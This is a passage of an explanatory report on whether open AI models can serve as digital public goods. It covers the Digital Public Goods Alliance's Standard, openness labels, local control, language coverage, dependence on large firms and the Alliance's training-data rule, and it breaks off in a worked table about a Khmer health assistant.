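# Open AI models as digital public goods: the development case, the Digital Public Goods Standard and the risks

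## What digital public goods are and what "open" means for an AI model

A digital public good (DPG) is open software, open data, open content or an open AI system that meets the DPG Standard, a set of nine requirements maintained by the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA). The Alliance is a UN-backed body of governments, UN agencies and other organisations. It recognises products that serve the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) and asks developers to show that they designed the product to do no harm. In 2025 it recognised Wikipedia and the Tor Browser, a tool for anonymous web browsing. The DPGA opened its newest category, AI systems, in May 2025, but it had not formally recognised any when Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues published *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a study for the Asian Development Bank.

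### Public goods in economics, and how far a model fits

Economists use "public good" in a narrower sense than most people do. Their definition goes back to Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public expenditure and rests on two properties. A good is non-rival when one person's use leaves as much for everyone else. It is non-excludable when keeping people from using it would be impossible or far too expensive. Street lighting has both properties and a pair of shoes has neither. A streaming service is non-rival but excludable, which makes it a "club good". A fish stock is rival, because each fish caught leaves one fewer for other boats, but it is hard to keep boats out. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, who developed these distinctions into a four-way typology, stressed that both properties come in degrees.

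An AI model is physically a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful outputs. The file itself comes close to a textbook public good, because copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact, and nobody can recall it once it has spread across the internet.

Running the model, however, takes chips, memory, electricity and somebody who can install, adapt and maintain it. A chip that is busy with one ministry's request cannot serve another's at the same time, and its owner can charge for its use or refuse access. The free file is therefore useful only together with ordinary private goods. Some small models run on a laptop, while the largest need racks of specialised hardware, and a ministry without that hardware cannot run them even if it downloads them. In a foreword to the study by Stinckwich and colleagues, Tshilidzi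 Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, distinguishes between "open", which describes a system's licence, and "public good", which describes who benefits.

People who work in the field also disagree about whether a digital public good should be a guaranteed service or something anyone can use without permission. One policymaker from a developing country, whom Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed, compared digital public goods to railways, water and electricity, which the state provides and guarantees to everyone. A technical developer took nearly the opposite view, that users must never have to ask anyone's permission. Even a licence clause as mild as "don't break the law" does damage, in this view, because users would have to ask the owner which law. The policymaker's examples are publicly provided services rather than public goods in Samuelson's sense, since a railway can turn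 away anyone without a ticket. A downloadable model can satisfy the developer as it stands, but it can satisfy the policymaker only if someone hosts it and pays the running costs.

A small survey in the same study is consistent with this. Its 37 respondents rated possible attributes of an AI public good from 1 to 5. Free access without third-party interference scored highest, at 4.70. The lowest score, 4.03, was for being free of charge, though respondents from countries less prepared for AI rated this attribute higher than others did. Respondents who rated "open-source" highly tended to rate public benefit and the SDGs lower. These correlations are weak evidence because the sample is so small, and they concern opinions about models rather than the models' effects.

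Markets also tend to supply too few public goods because anyone can use them without contributing, which economists call free-riding. Training a large model is expensive and a free download earns nothing directly, so someone with another motive has to pay, such as a company that hopes to sell related services, a foundation or a state.

### From a UN panel to a standard

The phrase "digital public good" was in use by April 2017, when Nicholas Gruen wrote about the public goods of the twenty-first century. It entered official use with the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up in July 2018. In its June 2019 report, the panel argued that countries should work together on data and digital public goods, so that useful technology could spread widely and governments could stop duplicating each other's work. Later that year, the governments of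 Norway and Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT launched the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) in response.

In June 2020 the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation included AI models among digital public goods, alongside software, data, standards and content. AI has therefore been part of the idea almost from the start, although the Digital Public Goods Alliance wrote its Standard mainly with software and data in mind. According to the Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard* page, the Standard kept nine of the 51 indicators that the Alliance had used for a first review of early-grade reading projects.

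The wording has since shifted from AI models to AI systems. A working group that the Digital Public Goods Alliance ran with UNICEF argued for the change in *Core Considerations for Exploring AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*. An AI system here means a model together with the data, code and interfaces that make it usable. The broader term includes the data that shaped the model and the way people interact with it, and many of the risks come from these.

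Governments took up the idea at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact. It commits them to develop, disseminate and maintain open AI models, open-source software, open data and open standards by 2030. Gimpel, who leads the DPGA Secretariat's work on AI, quotes the Compact's reason for backing digital public goods, which is that they "empower societies and individuals to direct digital technologies to their development needs." Under the same commitment, what governments support should also be "safe and secure". These two aims can conflict for an AI model, because a developer who discovers a danger after release cannot take the file back.

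### What the Alliance does and what it leaves to others

The DPGA sets the Standard, reviews products that their owners nominate and keeps a public registry of those that pass. Its Secretariat also brings members together and publishes each member's plans. The DPGA does not build, fund or regulate models. Governments can still use unlisted models or reject listed ones.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance reached 60 members in November 2026, when Kazakhstan, Kenya, the Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure and France's Inria Foundation joined at its annual meeting in Paris. *From individual projects to stronger communities* (2026), which announced the new members, also states that AI is not one of the Alliance's specific strategic targets, though much of its work involves AI. The Alliance's *DPG Registry* lists 259 products. Recognition lasts one year, after which the Alliance reassesses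 the product.

To get in, a product has to meet all nine indicators:

| No. | Indicator | What the owner must show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevance to the SDGs | The product helps to advance at least one goal |
| 2 | Approved open licence | For software, a licence that the Open Source Initiative has approved; for content, a Creative Commons licence |
| 3 | Clear ownership | Documents that establish who owns the product's assets |
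| 4 | Platform independence | No closed component that the product cannot do without, or an open alternative that needs no major changes |
| 5 | Documentation | Written accounts of the source code, use cases or functional requirements |
| 6 | Data extraction | A way to move non-personal data in and out in a non-proprietary format |
| 7 | Privacy and applicable laws | Design and development that comply with them |
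| 8 | Open standards and best practices | Design and development that follow the relevant ones |
| 9 | Do no harm by design | Design that anticipates and prevents harm |

The ninth indicator, do no harm, has three parts. Slides from FOSDEM, a yearly gathering of open-source developers in Brussels, list them as data privacy and security, inappropriate and illegal content, and protection from harassment. These headings suit a website or app where people post things better than they suit a model that writes text on request.

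For its registry, the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) reviews only the design of the core product and does not evaluate local implementations. If a health ministry put a listed diagnostic model into rural clinics, the review would have covered the model's design and documentation but not its use in the clinics. None of the nine indicators measures whether a product works well or how many people it has helped. The DPGA has begun to collect some of this information separately. In a 2026 pilot study of 18 products, it counted 244 deployments in 103 countries, nearly 40% of them still in a pilot or implementation phase, and warned that such counts are not a reliable guide to development impact. All 18 products were software, so the figures provide no track record for AI.

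### Degrees of openness

For ordinary software, "open" usually means that anyone may read the source code, run it, change it and pass it on. An AI model has more parts, and a developer can release some and keep the rest. A ministry that has the weights and the code for running them can operate the model on its own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on its own examples. The training code shows how the developer made the model. The training data lets an outsider check what the model learned from and, with enough computing power, rebuild it.

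The least open arrangement is access through a company's service, as with OpenAI's GPT-4. Users send text to the company's servers and receive an answer, but the company does not release the weights. Even if the service is cheap or free, users have no control over the model, and the company can change it, raise its price or withdraw it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download, whether or not the data and code are public. Meta's Llama 3.1 is a well-known example. Its licence allows broad use but sets conditions on naming and marketing, and requires very large platforms to ask Meta for separate permission. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B under a standard open-source licence without such conditions. People call both models "open", but neither developer published the training data.

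The Open Source AI Definition requires more. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source software licences, released it in October 2024 after two years of consultation. Under this pass-or-fail definition, everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must release the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself may stay private, so developers who trained a diagnostic model on patient records could meet the data requirement by describing the records thoroughly without publishing them. Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI, meets the definition.

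The Model Openness Framework, which Matt White and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead grades openness on a scale. It lists 17 components of a model's development, from the weights to the evaluation results, and classifies a model by which of them the developer has released under an open licence. The three classes are Open Model, Open Tooling and, at the top, Open Science, which includes the training data. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, fits the description of the top class because the institute published the training text along with the weights and code. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend the framework as a common vocabulary for comparing models but advise against using it as a pass mark.

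There is no worldwide agreement on which of these counts as "open". In a 2026 paper for the G7, the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, defined AI openness as broad public availability and ease of access to a model's key components and documentation, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. This definition is more useful for comparing how open models are than for deciding which ones count as open.

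On 29 May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 approved a non-binding vision statement that sets out four labels for how open an AI model is. "Weights Available AI" covers models whose licence restricts use, and would include Llama 3.1. "Open Weights AI" covers models with an open-source licence, such as Mixtral. "Open Source AI" also requires the training code and the training data, except where sharing the data is legally or technically impossible. "Open Source AI with Open Data" allows no exception. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft the text, notes that the third label follows its own definition in most respects but is stricter about data. A developer who could lawfully publish the data but prefers not to would not qualify for the exception.

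In common usage, "open-weight" covers both Llama 3.1 and Mixtral, but the G7's "Open Weights AI" covers only Mixtral, so the labels can mislead. It is safer to ask which components the developer has made available and with what restrictions. The G7 ministers want this information included in every claim that a model is open.

The ministers acknowledged that no commonly accepted definitions exist. Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) wrote much the same for the DPGA a few weeks later in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*. The DPGA is now reviewing its rules, which currently require open training and testing data and come closest to the strictest of the G7 labels. Llama 3.1 and Mixtral would both fail the data requirement before a reviewer reached the do-no-harm indicator.

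## Judging the development case: local control, languages and dependence on large firms

A model that fails the DPGA's data requirement may still be useful to a ministry, because most of the benefits that supporters claim for poorer countries come from the downloadable weights. Supporters expect open models to give these countries control over the systems they use, work in languages that large companies neglect, and reduce dependence on those companies. Published training data strengthens parts of this case, especially the claim about languages.

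### Local control

An organisation that has a copy of the weights decides where the model runs and when to replace it. A hospital can keep patient records on its own servers instead of sending them to a company abroad. Its staff can fine-tune the model on national treatment guidelines and know that the version they tested is the version in use. If the developer changes the terms for new versions or goes out of business, the old copy still works.

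Users of a hosted model have no such assurance. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of cybersecurity partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By several accounts, it was the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026).

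Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Americans lost access too, although the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes a restriction on non-US users. Foreign users were worse off than Americans only while access was being restored. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that on 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" but still restricted Fable 5. Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it was still arranging access for foreign partners. The government lifted the controls that day, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

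The general public abroad lost access to one new model, Fable 5, for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, and Fable 5 had been public for only three days, too short a time for many organisations to have come to rely on it. Reactions at the time suggested a larger disruption. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* described a new deal to train 50,000 employees of Tata Consultancy Services on Claude as "in limbo", though older Claude models still worked. The episode is weak evidence of actual damage but much better evidence of the risk, since one government's order stopped a service in every country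 on the day it arrived.

A model on a ministry's own servers would have kept running, but nobody could have downloaded Fable 5. The argument for local control applies only to models that developers choose to release, and this is its main difficulty. The Next Web judged that neither Sarvam nor Krutrim, the two Indian AI companies it discussed, was close to matching the withdrawn models. A ministry that needs the most capable system available may have to rent it.

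Owning a copy of a model also does little for an organisation that lacks the people to use it. One interviewee told Stinckwich and colleagues that countries must invest in local capacity alongside open access. The right to audit a model is likewise of little use to those who lack the capacity to do so. Research cited in their study found that tools for explaining a model's behaviour mostly help engineers debug their own models, and do much less for regulators or the people affected.

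Supporters can reply that a country does not have to choose one kind of model for everything. Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI* reports advice that firms should treat models as interchangeable, use closed models where they are clearly better, keep open-weight models that they can run themselves, and never let an essential service depend on something they cannot control. A ministry could follow this advice without buying a data centre, because competing hosting companies can run the same weights. It would still have to pay for a standby model and test it. Running the real service on that model for a day would show whether the plan works and how much quality would be lost.

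The longest record of local adaptation comes from ordinary software such as DHIS2, an open-source system that health ministries in more than 70 countries use to manage health data. Research on its growth, summarised by Stinckwich and colleagues, found that features suited to users worldwide can work against users in a particular place, and that donors' priorities can crowd out those of remote communities. Anyone may adapt open-source software, but those who can pay for the work benefit most.

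### Languages

A model learns a language from examples, and most languages have far less digital text than English. A company may see little profit in improving its model for a language with few paying customers. If the model's weights are open, a university or local firm can improve it themselves by training it further on text in that language. The Indian developer Sarvam went further and released its own open-source models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026.

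The need for AI that works in local languages is easy to establish. A government interviewee in the study by Stinckwich and colleagues said that AI without Khmer would be useless to Cambodians. Another pointed to projects in Lesotho and Indonesia that had added languages quickly. Neither example includes a measure of how well a model answers, which a ministry needs before it chooses a model.

How the developer built the model also matters. In 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, which they trained from scratch on openly documented data in more than 1,000 languages. SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia from the government-backed programme AI Singapore, has mostly taken a cheaper route. Several versions start from weights that Meta, Google or Alibaba had already released and add training on the region's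 languages.

The Swiss approach lets a Khmer speaker check what Khmer text the model was trained on and how much of it there was, but it requires a supercomputer and a public body willing to fund the work. A regional team that starts from a company's weights gets a capable model for a fraction of the cost. However, the team is bound by the company's licence conditions, and nobody outside the company can inspect the original training data. If the original model learned a false claim about a minority group, the team may find it only by testing.

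Neither approach guarantees good answers. A count of 1,000 languages doesn't measure quality in any one of them, and some may have contributed very little text. An average score for "African languages" can be high even if the model fails in the one language that a clinic uses. A ministry can get more relevant evidence by collecting real questions from its own service, putting them to both the open model and a closed one, and having native speakers mark the answers. If a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, its score is 70%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so a rival's 73% would be weak evidence that the rival is better.

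Language also affects cost. Models process text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Developers fix the list of tokens before training, usually using text that is mostly English, so words in other languages often break into more pieces. Suppose a health leaflet takes 1,000 tokens in English and 3,000 in a local language. At $2 per million tokens, processing the leaflet a million times costs $2,000 in English and $6,000 in the local language.

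A ministry that runs the model itself avoids the charge per token, but its servers do about three times the work, so they can serve only about a third as many people. The leaflet also takes up three times as much of the model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. With open weights, a skilled team can add tokens for its language and retrain the model to use them, which customers of a hosted service usually cannot do.

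Translation alone may not make a model fit for local use. Most datasets for medical AI come from a few rich or large countries, mainly the United States and China, according to research that Stinckwich and colleagues cite. A diagnostic model trained on them may produce fluent Swahili and still overestimate or underestimate how common a disease is in Tanzania. Listing in the DPGA's registry would not show that a model suits local conditions, because the DPG Standard does not require developers to adapt a product to any particular place, as Gimpel and Mirón Torres acknowledge.

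Better local models need more local data, and the DPGA has called for reusable tools to help countries collect and prepare it for open release. Some communities have good reason to hesitate to release their data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered recordings of Māori speech and used them to build its own speech-recognition tools. It refused to give the recordings to outside companies, partly because those companies could then sell Māori speakers services built from their own language. Open release would give the companies the recordings for free, and the speakers who made them would have no claim on what the companies built.

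Community data licences try to prevent this while still allowing reuse. Two African examples, NOODL and Esethu, include conditions such as benefit-sharing with the community or stricter terms for users in rich countries. Stinckwich and colleagues found support for such licences among people from developing countries and those working on community rights, while people who need unrestricted data may be warier.

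These licences are hard to enforce when a developer keeps its training data secret, because the community may never learn that its recordings were used. Open training data would make this easier to check, but data that carries such conditions is not fully open, so a model that respects the community's terms could fail the DPGA's open training data rule. A donor who pays for a language dataset therefore has to settle with the speakers, before collection starts, whether they want the widest possible use or a say in who uses it.

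### Dependence on large firms

In *Open (For Business)* (2023), David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker argue that open models do little to reduce the power of large technology companies. They accept that openness lets outsiders inspect and build on a model. But training and running one still takes chips and cloud services that a few companies control, as well as large amounts of data and skilled labour. Common programming tools also come from large companies, with PyTorch originating at Meta and TensorFlow at Google. When outsiders improve an open model or build on these tools, the companies can use the results in their own products. So a country can replace a closed model with an open one and still pay the same cloud provider.

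The figures on hardware support them. The research group Epoch AI, quoted by Nolan, estimates that the United States and China hold roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Even the European Union, far richer than most countries that digital public goods are meant to serve, relies on foreign suppliers for 70% of its cloud computing.

Changing this is expensive, as India's experience shows. In March 2024 the government approved a national AI programme with a budget of about ₹104 billion, and by June 2026 it had deployed around 38,000 AI chips. After the Anthropic episode, the investor Mohandas Pai called for ₹500 billion a year, nearly five times the programme's entire budget. Another investor, Hemant Mohapatra, replied that talent and access to computing matter more than capital. Few low-income countries could consider spending either amount.

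The DPGA's answer is to reduce the need for hardware. Gimpel and Mirón Torres favour small open models that do a particular task and run locally, which they say makes them easier to audit and keeps costs under control. They also want donors and development banks to help pay for computing facilities that do not tie users to one supplier. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should likewise develop smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match the scale of American ones.

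This reply is convincing for narrow tasks. A model that sorts citizens' letters by department does not need broad abilities, so a modest server may be enough to run it. The reply is less convincing for open-ended work, such as advising a patient who describes several symptoms in mixed languages, where a small model may make more mistakes. Critics are also right that somebody has to make the small model, and many teams start from a large company's weights. Dependence on large firms falls most in the daily running of the service, less in the supply of new models, and hardly at all in the supply of chips.

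Many of the leading open models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi, now come from China. They give countries worried about American export controls a second source of supply. After the shutdown, Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, urged India to use smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones. A Chinese developer cannot withdraw a copy that already runs on an Indian server, but it can stop releasing new versions or release them under a different licence. If a developer, Chinese or American, keeps its training data private, buyers cannot check what shaped the model's answers on contested political subjects, so they should test those answers directly.

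Upkeep is another weakness of products without a large company behind them. Koren and colleagues (2026), whose work Stinckwich and colleagues discuss, built an economic model of what happens when AI tools assemble software from open-source packages. In the model, users have less contact with the packages' maintainers. If maintainers earn their living through that contact, some stop contributing and the choice of packages shrinks. This result is theoretical and depends on the assumption about earnings. But open AI projects in poorer countries often have few maintainers to lose, so a donor should ask who will pay for the third year of maintenance as well as the first release.

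### How much the United Nations University study can show

Few sources are based on asking people in the field what they expect from open AI. Stinckwich and colleagues did this for a United Nations University study, surveying 37 people and interviewing 21, though their table of interviewees lists only 20. They chose interviewees for their expertise, partly through referrals from the Asian Development Bank, which commissioned the study. The interviews were in English and lasted 30 minutes to an hour, and many took place at conferences in Geneva and Singapore. The researchers recruited survey respondents by email and LinkedIn in January and February 2026.

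Interviewees from rich countries mostly valued open AI as a counterweight to private laboratories, while those from developing countries spoke more about catching up quickly and saving public money. The survey results fit this pattern. Free access scored highest overall and being free of charge lowest, but respondents in countries less ready for AI gave "free of charge" an average of 4.46 out of 5, against 3.79 in readier countries.

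That gap of 0.67 points is based on very few people. The averages imply about 13 respondents in the less ready group and 24 in the other. Even if both groups were random samples, which they were not, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 1.3 points. The survey compared ten attributes, so one or two gaps of this size could easily arise by chance. The views of English-speaking experts with LinkedIn accounts are also a poor guide to those of farmers who would use the model in Khmer.

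The result is still plausible, since a fee matters more where budgets are small. It gives donors a reason to ask who will pay the running costs, but they cannot use it to estimate how many people a fee would keep away. Respondents in less ready countries rated free access at 4.92, higher than the absence of a charge, so the result does not suggest that they would trade openness for a free closed service.

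## Checking an AI system against the Digital Public Goods Standard

A ministry or donor that accepts the development case for an open model can then ask whether the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) would list it. To get an AI system listed, its owner has to publish the data, code and model under open licences, document each part, and explain how the team looked for and dealt with possible harm. In July 2026, only three of the 243 products in the DPGA's registry were AI systems.

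### What the owner has to release

*Assessing data infrastructure* (2022), a review of the registry, reports that outsiders may nominate a product but cannot supply all the evidence. The Digital Public Goods Alliance accepts evidence on privacy, best practices and harm (indicators 7 to 9) only from someone with authority to speak for the project.

Ricardo Mirón Torres, the DPGA Secretariat's chief technology officer, set out the rules for AI when the category opened in May 2025. Mirón Torres (2025) divides a system into data, code and model, and the accepted licence depends on the part:

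| Part | What the owner publishes | Accepted licence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All datasets for training, validating and testing the system | One that meets the Open Definition, which lets anyone use, change and share the data |
| Code | Code for preparing data, training, validation and testing, and for running the model | One that the Open Source Initiative has approved |
| Model structure | The type of model, its architecture and its layers | One that the Open Source Initiative has approved |
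| Model parameters | The weights and related settings | Terms that conform to the Open Source Definition, the Initiative's test for software licences |

Llama 3.1 would fail the data requirement, and its weights would also fail because Meta's licence restricts use. Mixtral's weights would pass. A thorough description of the data is not enough to pass. Web text is an awkward case because most web pages carry no open licence, and a developer can put a licence on a collection without owning its contents.

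### The documents and the five do-no-harm headings

The owner also submits a datasheet, a model card, a risk assessment, and instructions that a technical person new to the system could follow to install and run it. The datasheet describes the data's source, contents and limitations, and how the team collected and cleaned it. The model card lists the intended and out-of-scope uses, the main accuracy figures and the known weaknesses.

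Applicants can use any template, according to *5. Documentation*, a page of the DPGA's wiki for applicants. Some useful information is optional, including the consent terms for the data and accuracy figures for different groups of users. A developer could therefore report one average score for 40 languages and leave out the score for Khmer.

The risk assessment supports the ninth indicator. In the Standard's own words, a product must be "designed to anticipate, prevent, and do no harm by design". The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025) repeated the key phrase when it explained its new privacy rules in September 2025. For AI systems, the developer has to provide information under five headings:

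- Proportionality: the effects on people, especially vulnerable groups, and how the team consulted those with a stake in the system.
- Bias and fairness: how the team assessed fairness, and what it does to monitor and reduce bias.
- Risks and harms: validation tests, possible misuse or unintended use, and guardrails.
- Mitigations: checks on accuracy, robustness and security, and arrangements for oversight and control.
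- Transparency: how the model reaches its outputs, what users are told, and whether AI-generated content carries a label.

The DPGA has been inconsistent about whether this document is compulsory. Mirón Torres called the five headings minimum requirements, and the wiki lists the assessment as required, but in June 2026 Gimpel and Mirón Torres described it as "recommended". Applicants should treat it as compulsory, since both pages that explain the rules describe it that way.

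### How many systems are listed

The three entries in the registry conflict with Marwala's statement, in the foreword to the June 2026 study by Stinckwich and colleagues, that "not a single AI system" had received formal recognition under the Standard. The registry is the better source because it is the DPGA's own record of what it has approved. Both could be right if the approvals came after Marwala wrote the foreword.

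Recognition lasts only a year, so if the DPGA kept to its schedule, any system listed in July 2026 had passed a review since July 2025, after the new rules took effect. That includes any entries that date from an older category called "AI model", in which *Assessing data infrastructure* found four of the registry's 87 products in February 2022. A ministry can see the current names by filtering the registry by "Open AI System", and should do so before relying on a developer's claim to be listed.

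The DPGA has had more success listing materials for building AI. In October 2026 it launched a collection of digital public goods for AI developers. The announcement, *Launching the DPG4AI Collection* (2026), mentions data infrastructure, language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models among the first entries, but no AI model.

### The dispute over training data

The data rule is probably the main reason the list is so short. It is also stricter than the DPGA's own expert group advised. The DPGA and UNICEF convened this group in 2023, and it had more than 50 members from UN agencies, universities, companies and open-source organisations. In August 2024 the group sent its advice to the DPG Standard Council, which maintains the Standard.

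Gimpel's *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* reports that the community of practice considered grading systems by openness but chose a pass-or-fail test, partly because the Standard has no grades. The group proposed using the Open Source AI Definition, which accepts detailed information in place of data that a developer cannot share. It also recommended that developers release as much data as possible. Those who could not publish everything could offer an open subset, a sample, synthetic data modelled on the original, or instructions for requesting access.

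The group did not reach full consensus. Many members doubted that a system could be truly open without its training data, and they feared the DPGA would lose a chance to press developers to publish the data.

The Council decided to require all the data. In *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods*, Nordhaug (2024), writing as chief executive of the DPGA Secretariat, gave as one reason that relevance to the SDGs, platform independence and harm prevention all depend on access to the data. With it, a second team can rebuild a model if the first one disappears, and outsiders can search for private records or abusive text that the model may have learned from.

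Nordhaug also wanted consistency, because the DPGA had just limited its data and content categories to fully open licences and a softer rule for AI could undermine them. Finally, questions of consent, licensing and privacy law were still unsettled, and the DPGA wanted to hear more from people in developing countries before it allowed exceptions. Nordhaug accepted that fewer systems might qualify and left room for a more permissive rule later.

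The main difficulty is sensitive data. Indicator 7 requires compliance with privacy law, so a developer who trained a diagnostic model on identifiable patient records usually cannot publish those records and still meet the indicator. The expert group's first paper, published by the Digital Public Goods Alliance in 2023, had already concluded that access to sensitive datasets "must be limited and managed". In their foreword to the study by Stinckwich and colleagues, Stephanie Hung and Antonio Zaballos of the Asian Development Bank warned more broadly that requiring full openness of training data and weights could make misuse easier.

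Stinckwich and colleagues recommend that the DPGA describe degrees of openness and create a route for governed data access, which means sharing sensitive data under set conditions. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025) describes institutions that could manage this access, such as data trusts and cooperatives. For example, a hospital network could place its records with a trust, which would decide which researchers may use them and for what purpose. The trust could also require the researchers to share the benefits with the patients' communities.

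The DPGA kept its fixed threshold. Gimpel and Mirón Torres replied in June 2026 that a more permissive rule would "quietly chip away" at the core ideas behind digital public goods. They conceded that some useful systems trained on sensitive data cannot qualify today. They propose developing better tools for governing data before deciding how the Standard should change.

Which side is more convincing depends on what people need the data for. An auditor with permission can check patient records for bias without anyone publishing them, so governed access may be enough for safety checks. It is much less useful to a small company in Phnom Penh that wants to rebuild the model, because the company would need the trust's consent. The DPGA's rule protects the company's freedom but disadvantages medicine and other fields where the best data is private. The DPGA's argument that the rule prevents harm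 is weaker, since publishing patient records would itself do harm.

Openness can also help well-resourced organisations at the expense of historically disadvantaged communities, as the Digital Public Goods Alliance acknowledged in July 2026. It was responding to AI companies that collect open content on a large scale and give nothing back, which raises server bills for projects that are often run by volunteers. The Alliance published guidance on defences, such as limits on automated downloads, but did not propose moving away from openness.

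The DPGA was reviewing the data rule in June 2026, a year after the update. It had announced no outcome by 18 November, so the requirement for fully open data still stood. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) announced that month that Kazakhstan plans to test frameworks for AI digital public goods on its own national projects, with the Asian Development Bank and the United Nations University. These tests may provide some practical evidence. Meanwhile, the small, specialised models that the DPGA favours can meet the rule more easily.

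### Limits of the do-no-harm indicator

The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2026) wrote that without guardrails and strong governance, openness "remains a hollow term". The ninth indicator is meant to supply some of those guardrails, but it relies on developers to describe their own precautions. The 2025 rules do not require an independent test, a minimum score or a limit on what a model can do. None of the five headings would automatically exclude a model that is good at writing malicious software.

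The rules also give developers a reason not to test thoroughly for harm. Developers must show that they took suitable measures "if potential harm was identified", so a team that tests lightly will find less to fix. It cannot skip testing altogether, because it has to explain how it tested for bias and security. But a reviewer who has only the team's own account may struggle to tell how careful the tests were.

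The expert group acknowledged this problem in its 2023 paper, noting that developers have legal and commercial reasons to declare their systems fair or free of bias. The group wrote that public verification would be preferable but left that task for later. In 2024 it proposed three compulsory safeguards: a risk assessment for the intended use, a guide to responsible use and a plan for building in safety. The wiki's list of required documents includes the risk assessment but no separate guide or plan.

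The review is also limited because it happens before most uses of the model. A developer may have tested a model with doctors, while a ministry later offers it to patients who cannot recognise a wrong dose. A ministry that changes the model or its users needs a new risk assessment, even if the original model is listed.

Defenders of a light review point to the cost of a stricter one. Gimpel reports that the expert group considered smaller teams' limited resources when deciding which safeguards to make compulsory. A university group can write a risk assessment itself, but may be unable to pay outsiders to test its model. If the DPGA demanded an audit from everyone, it could exclude the local developers it most wants to help. This is a good argument against requiring one heavy test for all systems, but a weaker one against requiring independent tests for high-risk systems, such as those that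 give medical advice, because a donor could pay for them.

Another defence is that recognition expires after a year unless the product passes a new review. Under the DPGA's archiving policy, products lose active status if their owners do not provide the required documents within 90 days. These rules help remove abandoned projects and give the DPGA a chance to act on new evidence. However, a dangerous fault could go unnoticed for months, and another review of the documents may not reveal it.

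The DPGA's defenders can also correctly say that no product standard can control every use. This means a ministry can learn little from a listing about whether a system is safe in its own clinics. Stinckwich and colleagues want the Standard to include evidence that a system is ready for public services, such as tests in the setting where people will use it. Gimpel and Mirón Torres think the model card, datasheet and risk assessment already cover these recommendations. Those documents are a useful start, but none requires the ministry that will use the system to test it.

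### Why the expert group rejected responsible AI licences

Some developers try to control later use through a responsible AI licence, which allows broad use of a model but forbids listed harmful uses. The expert group considered these licences, including the one for BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research project, but decided not to recommend them.

One reason Gimpel gives is that limiting what a product can be used for conflicts with the open-source freedom to use it for any purpose. Members also worried that developers would treat the licence as a substitute for careful testing. Above all, the group thought the licences would not prevent harm because they were too hard to enforce.

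The argument about enforcement is strongest for criminals, who can ignore a licence and hide their identity. It is weaker for large companies and government departments, whose lawyers may refuse to approve a use the licence forbids. A responsible AI licence might therefore prevent some harm by organisations that obey contracts. But accepting such licences would require the DPGA to give up a basic principle of open source. Developers who adopt one cannot currently get their models listed.

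### An invented example: a Khmer health assistant

Suppose a health ministry builds an assistant to answer questions in Khmer about vaccination. It starts with an open-weight model that a company has released under a standard open-source licence without disclosing anything about the training data. The ministry fine-tunes the model on 20,000 questions and answers written by its own staff, then publishes this dataset, its code and the new weights under open licences. Nurses check 500 test answers, and the ministry reports the errors and its corrections in a risk assessment.

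The ministry could expect roughly these results:

| Indicator | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Relevance to the SDGs | Pass | The assistant supports the goal on health |
| 2. Open licence | Fail | The company has not released its training data |
| 3. Clear ownership | Pass | The ministry can document who owns the assistant |
| 4. Platform independence | Uncertain | It runs on open software, but a new base model would mean retraining and retesting |
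| 5. Documentation | Fail | The ministry cannot say where the company's data came from |
| 6. Data extraction | Pass | Staff can export the questions and answers as plain text |
| 7. Privacy and applicable laws | Uncertain | The ministry can protect users' questions but cannot check the company's data for personal information |
| 8. Standards and best practices | Pass | The ministry follows recognised standards for health software |
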